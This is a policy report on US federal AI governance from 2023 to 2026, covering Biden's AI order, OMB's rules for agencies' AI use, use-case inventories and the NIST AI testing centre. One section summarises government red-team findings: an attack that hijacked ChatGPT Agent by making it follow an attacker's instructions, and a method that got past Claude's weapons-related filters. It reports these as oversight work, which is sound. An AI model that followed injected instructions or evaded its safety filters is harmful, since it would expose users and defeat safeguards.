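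Not all of these recruits added to the government's ability to test AI. OSTP wanted people who could test and audit models, among other skills, but the examples in the fact sheets were speeding up permits, advising on AI investments and writing policy for agencies' own use of AI. The totals also combined AI specialists with people in "AI-enabling" jobs, which could include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters.

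The White House published the number of people hired, which does not show how many stayed. Keeping them became harder after January 2025. Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day and turned the US Digital Service, one of the recruitment programmes, into the base for his cost-cutting campaign. From February, agencies dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with few job protections. Many of the AI recruits were recent enough to be at risk. The special hiring powers were more durable on paper, because the Office of Personnel Management had authorised direct hiring until the end of 2028 unless it decided to stop sooner.

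The pilot National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) did best of the five. It gives researchers and students computing time, data and access to AI models that they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline, with contributions from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 companies and other organisations. It supported 35 projects in May, more than 80 research teams by July and more than 150, in 34 states, by October. Some worked on AI safety and deepfake detection.

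The NAIRR pilot continued after the repeal. The Trump administration endorsed the project in its AI Action Plan, and in 2025 NSF invited proposals to run a lasting operations centre. But NAIRR mostly builds capacity in universities. The government may benefit later from the methods and trained people, but NAIRR doesn't give officials access to unreleased models or the power to delay their release.

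| Output | First appeared | Time for public comment | Users | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI guidance | April 2024 (final in July) | About five weeks | Voluntary, and hard to trace | Remained available; NIST told to revise the parent framework |
| Developers' reports | January 2024 | 30 days, on the later quarterly rule | Commerce Department | Order's instruction lapsed; quarterly rule never took effect under Biden |
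| DNA screening framework | April 2024 | None required by the order | Intended for DNA suppliers and federally funded laboratories | Replacement due August 2025; OSTP missed the date |
| AI hiring | Late 2023 | Not applicable | Agencies, with over 250 hires by October 2024 | Hiring freeze and dismissals; official totals omit departures |
| Research computing pilot | January 2024 | Not applicable | Over 150 research teams by October 2024 | Continued; NSF sought an operator for a lasting centre |

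### Thin guidance, or none at all

Critics of the pace can point to work that was on time but incomplete. The order gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for red-team tests of the most capable models. On the due date, the new AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out the order, released a draft for comment, and the White House counted the task as complete. Homeland Security was supposed to develop a way to stress-test DNA screening, and by October 2024 it had "an initial framework with principles". Both tasks were among those most closely connected to testing, and the difficult technical work still had to be done when their deadlines passed.

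Haste may not have been the main cause. In 2024, researchers had no settled method for testing a model for dangerous capabilities, so another six months might have produced only a longer draft. Research on rushed regulations suggests that tight deadlines can weaken analysis, but nobody seems to have compared these documents with similar ones written with more time. NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that an agency can do a fairly thorough job in nine months if it has expert staff and has already begun the work.

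Supporters of the deadlines have better evidence from this order than from the earlier ones. When GAO checked in December 2023, OMB was more than two years late with the guidance on buying and using AI that Congress had required in 2020. Biden's order gave OMB, which works for the president, 150 days to issue guidance on much of the same subject, and OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. But the deadline may not be the only reason OMB was on time. AI had become a much more urgent political subject after the release of ChatGPT, and the White House AI Council was checking progress.

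Stanford's figures also allow a rough comparison of tasks with and without deadlines. By June 2024 it had verified 54 of the 150 requirements as complete, and 49 of those were due within 180 days. So at most five of the 42 tasks without deadlines (12%) had been verified, compared with 71% of the dated tasks that had fallen due. The gap exaggerates the effect of deadlines, because many undated tasks were continuing duties that Stanford would normally mark as in progress. Stanford HAI wrote that agencies had also verifiably completed dated tasks in earlier orders at a considerably higher rate than undated ones, although the numbers were small (7 of 22, against 4 of 17).

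Deadlines probably mattered least for the two outputs that lasted best. NIST's working group was already meeting before the order, and a federal task force had published a plan for the research resource in January 2023. Both outputs might well have appeared without Biden's deadlines, though perhaps a year later. Both also belonged to agencies with their own budgets and legal duties. The developers' reports most clearly would not have existed without the order, and little protected them after its repeal.

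In 2024 some observers expected the pace of the agencies' work to protect it. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) suggested that the order would be much harder for a Trump administration to repeal if agencies had already completed most of it. On the order's first anniversary, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for the next president to "throw those specs away and start from scratch". The repeal turned out to be easy, but Carson was partly right about the outputs, since the new administration kept the research pilot and set out to revise NIST's framework rather than abolish it.

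A slower timetable would not have solved this problem. Longer deadlines would have given agencies more time to consult and test their methods, but with an election a year away, they would also have pushed more of the work past inauguration day. Biden could instead have set an early date for the permanent reporting rule and fewer dates for reports and plans.

The Department of Energy's work shows what the deadlines could achieve when an agency already had the means. The order gave the department 270 days to plan and, as far as its budget allowed, build tools for testing whether AI models could help someone cause nuclear, biological or other harm, using existing solutions where possible. The department runs 17 national laboratories, with their own weapons scientists and supercomputers. By October 2024 it had used its new tools to test models for nuclear risks, one of the few results on the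 White House's long list that involved the government testing a model.

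## Rules for the government's own use of AI, 2023 to 2026

Federal agencies use AI, for example, to help doctors review breast exams and to let immigration agents check a person's identity from a photo. In 2024 and again in 2025, OMB told agencies to put safeguards around their riskiest systems by a fixed date or stop using them. An agency can't fully meet such a deadline by publishing a document, so agencies' responses to these deadlines are better evidence of oversight than their responses to most of the tasks in the AI orders.

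### What OMB kept, renamed and dropped

The first set of rules was M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order, and issued the final version in March 2024. After revoking the order, Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum, according to GAO. OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept most of the main duties.

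| Duty | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Main authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | Within 60 days | Kept | Executive orders |
| Convene a board of senior officials (major agencies) | Within 60 days, meeting at least twice a year | Kept, within 90 days, with no set number of meetings | Executive orders |
| Publish a compliance plan | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Kept | AI in Government Act of 2020 |
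| Publish an AI use case inventory | Every year | Kept | Advancing American AI Act of 2022 |
| Follow minimum practices for risky uses | By 1 December 2024 | Shortened, and due by 3 April 2026 | Executive orders |

M-24-10 had two categories of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 merged them into one, "high-impact" AI. Under both memoranda, a system qualifies only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that seriously affects people's rights or safety.

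Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, wants to use an AI tool that helps review colonoscopy results. Under M-25-21, it must first test the tool. If the supplier won't share the model, staff can feed the tool test cases and check its answers, or send the supplier test data and get back the results. The department must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the department who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a responsible official signs to accept the risk. Once doctors start using the tool, the department must monitor it, train the doctors and maintain human oversight. Where appropriate, patients must be able to appeal against the tool's effects and send comments.

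For AI that affected people's rights, M-24-10 also required agencies to check whether it worked less well for some demographic groups and to tell people when it led to a decision against them. Where practicable, agencies also had to let people choose to have a human handle their case. M-25-21 dropped all three requirements, although an impact assessment must still describe any planned steps against unlawful discrimination.

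M-25-21 also made it easier for agencies to avoid the practices. Both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes are risky, such as diagnosing patients. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed system did not count as risky, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing. M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. M-24-10 had exempted only controlled tests and evaluations of products an agency might buy.

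Statutes explain only part of what survived. Congress had required the compliance plans and inventories, so OMB could not drop them. But OMB also kept the chief AI officers and boards, for which the Executive Office of the President cited only executive orders. One was Trump's 2020 order, which had already directed agencies to test their AI and to fix or retire systems that broke its principles. Trump could therefore keep the minimum practices without accepting an idea that began with Biden.

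The checks for discrimination also had little protection in statute. According to GAO's summary, the 2020 act required OMB to identify best practices for addressing discriminatory effects, which is weaker than requiring agencies to test for them. An agency can meet the two duties with the firmest basis in law by producing a document. The duty to test a system or switch it off depends mainly on presidential policy, so a later administration could withdraw it with a new memorandum.

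### Chief AI officers with other jobs

Stanford HAI's white paper *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) is the most complete review of M-24-10's implementation. It covers what 266 agencies had made public by 20 October 2024.

Eighty of the agencies (30%) had publicly named a chief AI officer, though the share was 94% among large agencies. Others may have given OMB a name without announcing it. But 89% of the 80 officers already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. Just over half of the officers had identifiable experience in technology outside government, and only a minority of those seemed to have worked mainly on AI.

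Oversight isn't necessarily weak when the chief AI officer holds a second job. A chief information officer, for example, may already control approvals and budgets that a newcomer would have to fight for. But combining the jobs adds no staff, and most agencies had not asked Congress for AI money. The agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's office, which might pay for one or two specialists. The main exception was the Defense Department, with a proposed $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

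Fifty-five agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memorandum. Nineteen of the 24 major agencies met the September deadline, and the other five followed within weeks. Of 11 other large agencies, three were on time and three were a few weeks late.

The 42 compliance plans differed widely in detail:

| What the plan included | Plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
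| An internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use, such as money or staff | 28 | 67% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| How those safeguards work in practice | 9 | 21% |

Nearly every agency had a committee, but few explained how their safeguards worked. The plans were due more than two months before the minimum practices, so some agencies may still have been working out the details.

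### Inventories that grew faster than they improved

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both relied on agencies knowing which AI systems they had. When GAO checked the inventories for fiscal year 2022, 20 of 23 civilian agencies had listed a total of 1,241 uses, about 200 of them in operation. Only five of the 20 provided complete information for every entry. Agencies left out the stage of development for 346 entries. Nine agencies listed 277 research projects that they should have excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The VA gave "FDA approved" as a stage of development, explaining that none of the permitted choices fitted.

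GAO told the 15 agencies with gaps or errors to correct them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) submitted its 2023 inventory in response, but GAO found gaps remained. GAO does not appear to have repeated its full check on later inventories, so it is hard to say how much accuracy has improved.

The lists have become longer. OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026, with 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. About half, 1,818, were in pilots or full use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105%, from 1,757 uses the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024. Late filings probably explain the difference, since the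 official *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes a 2024 list current only to 16 December.

Part of the growth came from changes in what agencies counted. NASA reported 390 uses in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the last jump to new reporting rules that brought in research projects, and said the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000, so real use probably grew as well. GAO had already found that the number of uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

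The inventories became more useful in 2024, when agencies had to start identifying their risky uses and describing how they were managing the risks. OMB also began to publish the combined list on the code-sharing site GitHub, which made agencies easier to compare. But some agencies still leave out the identification numbers that would let readers follow a system from year to year, and Brookings notes that the lists don't account for AI deployed through DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting campaign. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA had described its safeguards in less detail in 2025 than in 2024.

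Agencies classed 12% of the 2025 uses as high-impact, compared with about 16% classed as affecting rights or safety the year before. These percentages work out to about 340 uses in 2024 and 430 in 2025, so the number rose even though the share fell. NASA's research projects account for some of the fall in the share.

Agencies decided that a further 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories that OMB presumes to be. Many reasoned that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler said it might confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all. M-24-10 used the same test, so this problem predates the Trump administration. But Friedler's alternative could cover a chatbot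 that summarises files for a caseworker, and agencies would have to spread their few reviewers over many more systems.

### What agencies did when the deadline arrived

Agencies had plenty of warning about the minimum practices. M-24-10 let them ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, to 1 December 2025 at the latest. M-25-21 set a new deadline four months after that and has no provision for extensions. A chief AI officer can still waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical work.

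FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026 and checked the agencies' inventories for changes (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| VA | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and took four uses out of deployment |
| Labor Department | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
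| State Department | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| EPA | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| Energy Department | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
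| DHS, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The VA's four systems are the best evidence that the deadline changed what agencies did. The department either retired them or moved them back to pre-deployment, where staff should not be relying on them. But FedScoop's account doesn't identify the systems or give the reasons. They may have failed a test, lacked paperwork or not been useful. Retirement was not unusual, as about 9% of all the uses in the 2025 inventory had been retired.

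There seems to be no public record of an agency testing a named system under these rules, finding a specific fault and withdrawing the system because of it. The State Department's retired pilot is not such a case, since a spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any of its uses.

Relabelling a system can be legitimate. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant is not an obvious example of high-impact AI. The EPA was still confirming the status of its systems when the deadline passed, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page lists revised files from 7 April and 4 May. But M-25-21 required the EPA to stop using any high-impact system that did not follow the practices, and it still listed one as deployed.

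The changes at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, are harder to defend. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photo of a person with government records, although it had not completed the impact assessment. DHS had posted no update when the April deadline passed. When it did update its inventory, ICE had moved a high-impact tool for capturing and analysing licence plates back to the pilot stage, according to FedScoop. ICE gave no reason and deleted all the entries on the tool's safeguards, which had read "in-progress". A pilot is exempt from the practices only if it is limited in scale and duration.

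DHS had some excuse for being late. A partial government shutdown had restricted its work for more than 50 days by April, after a 43-day shutdown the previous year. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because officials knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

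FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. In one case, the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool did not need a waiver because the department classed it as not high-impact. At least one agency has set a stricter standard than OMB's. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

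Agencies have granted few waivers, but that number is a poor measure of how many systems lack safeguards, because relabelling a system or calling it a pilot can be less trouble than granting a waiver. A chief AI officer who grants one must justify it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

Neither GAO nor any inspector general appears to have published an audit of the April deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) came out ten days after the deadline but dealt with the lessons agencies should learn from buying AI. The evidence of compliance therefore comes almost entirely from the agencies themselves. The inventories don't show whether a test was any good, but reporters can compare versions to see when a label changed or an entry disappeared.

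### Exceptions and staff cuts after the deadline

Later in 2026, two agencies took steps that could leave fewer systems under the rules. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). M-25-21, however, presumes that AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening is high-impact. The two positions are consistent if the AI plays only a small part in each decision. Having a person make the final choice isn't enough, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

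In October, DHS adopted a new AI directive that allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it, even a ban on a particular use. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the provision alarmed experts. OMB's waivers are much narrower, since they cover only the minimum practices and require a risk assessment for the specific system. The directive can't exempt DHS from M-25-21, but it makes the department's additional limits on AI easier to waive.

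Agencies also need enough staff to follow the practices. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it impractical to keep a person involved in the work of AI systems (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). One official's comment can't show how common the problem is. But M-25-21 requires human oversight of every high-impact use unless the chief AI officer waives it. Without a waiver, a department with too few people to oversee its systems would have to hire more or stop using some of them.

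## The federal AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

A small office in NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, evaluates advanced AI models. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Many people associate it with Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, yet the office was still publishing tests of new models in May 2026.

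### Whether Biden's order created it

The order did not create the institute. In its safety section (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI and for developers' own red-team tests, launch an initiative on benchmarks, and help make testing environments available. None of these tasks required NIST itself to test a company's model. The section did create a similarly named committee, the AI Safety and Security Board, to advise the Department of Homeland Security.

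The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the institute "not a direct output" of the order and says the department used powers it had long held. In the title of its press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) said it was acting "at the direction of" the president. Both accounts can be right, because a president can tell a cabinet secretary to set up an office without putting the instruction in an executive order.

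The announcement also coincided with an international AI summit in Britain, which Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. Britain was setting up a similar institute, and the Americans promised to work with it. The summit probably influenced the announcement's timing at least as much as the order did.

But the order gave the department a good reason to hire quickly. NIST had guidelines due in July 2024, and the press release said the institute would support the department's tasks under the order. It also said the institute would focus particularly on evaluating the most advanced models, which went beyond NIST's duties under the order. So the deadlines helped justify the institute, but the department itself chose the institute's most distinctive work.

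Another deadline in the order later raised the institute's standing. White House officials had 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the memorandum put the institute at the centre of the government-wide approach to testing advanced models. It also gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two models before their release, if companies cooperated. This deadline was for testing rather than for a document, but the institute had already signed the agreements it needed and completed its first such test.

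### Thirty people and $10 million a year

Raimondo named the institute's first leaders in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* lists Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reported that Congress then set aside $10 million to start the institute in its fiscal year 2024 spending law. That was several months after the department announced the institute, so it had made its promises before it had money specifically for them.

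By January 2025 the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). They included computer scientists and security experts from places such as Stanford and MIT. There seems to be no official staff count for later years.

The centre's budget has hardly changed. Congress funded most of the government for fiscal year 2025 at roughly the previous year's level, and for 2026 it gave the centre "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) puts that amount at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart. Over the same years, the number of important models grew, and they became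 harder to test because many now carry out long tasks as agents.

The institute also convened a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations to work on AI safety. Its members could supply ideas and comments, but their joining didn't add anyone to the institute's testing team.

### Access that companies can refuse

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements with the institute. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public access to the results, and other leading developers had not signed any.

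The institute used this access with its British counterpart. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, and published joint reports in November and December. In one part of the o1 test, the American institute gave the model 40 public hacking exercises. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The testers called their results preliminary because they had limited time, and neither institute had the power to hold a model back.

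These were real gains in capacity. A year earlier, no American civilian office had regularly examined commercial models before the public could use them. But the access came from negotiations with two companies, and no deadline in Biden's order had required it.

### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre's early publications under its new name concentrated on Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for these evaluations but set no deadline. The centre published its first large comparison that September. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST later published an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that also scored how closely models' answers followed the Chinese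 Communist Party's positions.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, shows how the centre tests models (CAISI, 2026). The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The testers ran it on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that they had set it up correctly.

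They then compared it with three American models on nine benchmarks. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
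| FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

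To combine these results, the centre borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ, every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best explained all the scores, giving equal weight to the five subject areas. It then put the abilities on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

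The centre's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only two months. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

Still, the size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. In mathematics, DeepSeek's model was within three or four percentage points of GPT-5.5. Most of its disadvantage came from the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The centre built two of these three tests itself. It hasn't released the PortBench tasks, so outsiders can't easily check them, but if it did, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not. DeepSeek's hacking score was also an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

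DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where the centre could compare costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre had reported in September that DeepSeek was behind on cost, so the new result shows it was willing to publish a finding that was less welcome in Washington.

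The evaluation is good evidence of skilled staff and sound methods. It is not evidence about access, because anyone could download the model, and it could not have affected the release, which had already happened. It measured what the model could do, including hacking, but did not test whether the model's safeguards would prevent misuse.

### Fixes to products, but no known delays

The companies say the centre's work has changed some safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described an attack the centre had found against ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined two ordinary software flaws with a trick that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time, and would have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within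 one business day.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. American and British government testers had repeatedly tried to get past the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous weapons. They found a method that worked on a wide range of forbidden questions, and Anthropic said it redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

These are the clearest cases of the centre's findings changing a decision. The companies published these accounts voluntarily and had an interest in appearing cooperative, but they seem unlikely to have invented such detailed admissions. In these cases, the centre gained most of its influence by helping engineers who wanted to find the flaws.

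No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of a finding by the centre. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether a test by the centre contributed to the order. The secretary can evidently stop a product by treating it as an export matter, but the centre can only report what it finds.

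### The repeal and the first new name

Bloomberg Law's count of 30 employees dates from the day after Trump revoked Biden's order. The institute kept operating because the order had not created it. A month later, Fortune (2025) cited reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly people still on probation. The institute was bound to have many of them because it had begun hiring only a year earlier. Kelly had already left, and Fortune judged the institute "effectively done for".

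The centre lost some staff in 2025 but kept enough to publish its first DeepSeek evaluation that September. It's hard to say how many testers left, and the reported figure of 500 referred to planned job cuts across all of NIST.

Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. He said in a statement, quoted in techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. The change was smaller than dropping the word "safety" suggests. According to Bloomberg Law, the old institute had already focused mainly on risks to public safety and national security. The evaluations of Chinese models were the most visible addition.

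In 2026 the centre also gained access to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online reference guide. By June 2026 it therefore had wider access than Biden's institute ever did, although it had no more money and no deadline had prompted the agreements.

### Fewer public results in 2026

In April 2026 the department hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month.

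Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI did not mention the centre. It put the National Security Agency and other security agencies in charge of secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and listed NIST only as one of the agencies to consult on part of the work. Around the same time, the centre announced its new agreements with companies, then took the announcement down. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that officials had ordered the removal while the White House was still working on the executive order. The removal may not have affected the agreements themselves.

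When Axios asked about the centre's absence from the order, White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The Commerce Department declined to answer. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne who had worked in the Obama administration, said people would ask whether the centre's role "is being reduced or simply redefined".

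The public reports stopped next. On 9 June, less than six weeks after the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out the new order, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office about the reports, noting that they came "on the heels of" the order (Budd, 2026).

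Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after about three months. The Commerce Department said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while he looked for a successor, whom Commerce officials expected to name within weeks.

More than three months later they still hadn't. By then the centre had its third name. The change probably follows from a September order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that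 the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted in the ABC News version of the story feared that White House staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and possibly more money. Both could happen, since an office with the president's attention may find it easier to get a model fixed but harder to publish a result that embarrasses him or a company he favours.

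The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal AI policy, and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. In September he had also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, although the centre was built for similar work, checking companies' claims about their models.

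The centre's staff may still be testing as much as before and sending the results to the White House or security agencies, and some findings about hacking or biological weapons should stay secret. But people outside government can no longer judge the quality of the work, as they could with the DeepSeek report.

### The House bill

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. It has come closest with the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the news that the centre had paused its reports. The bill would give the centre another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

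Roll Call reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, twice the current amount. Obernolte himself called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, told members that the funding should perhaps be higher (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*), but he didn't want the argument to endanger the bill.

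An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year. Obernolte's colleague Scott Franklin backed an increase for fiscal year 2027, according to Capitol Releases.

The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also proposed wider legislation that would put the centre into law and have it certify outside auditors for the largest AI developers. They introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

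### Useful enough to keep, easy to silence

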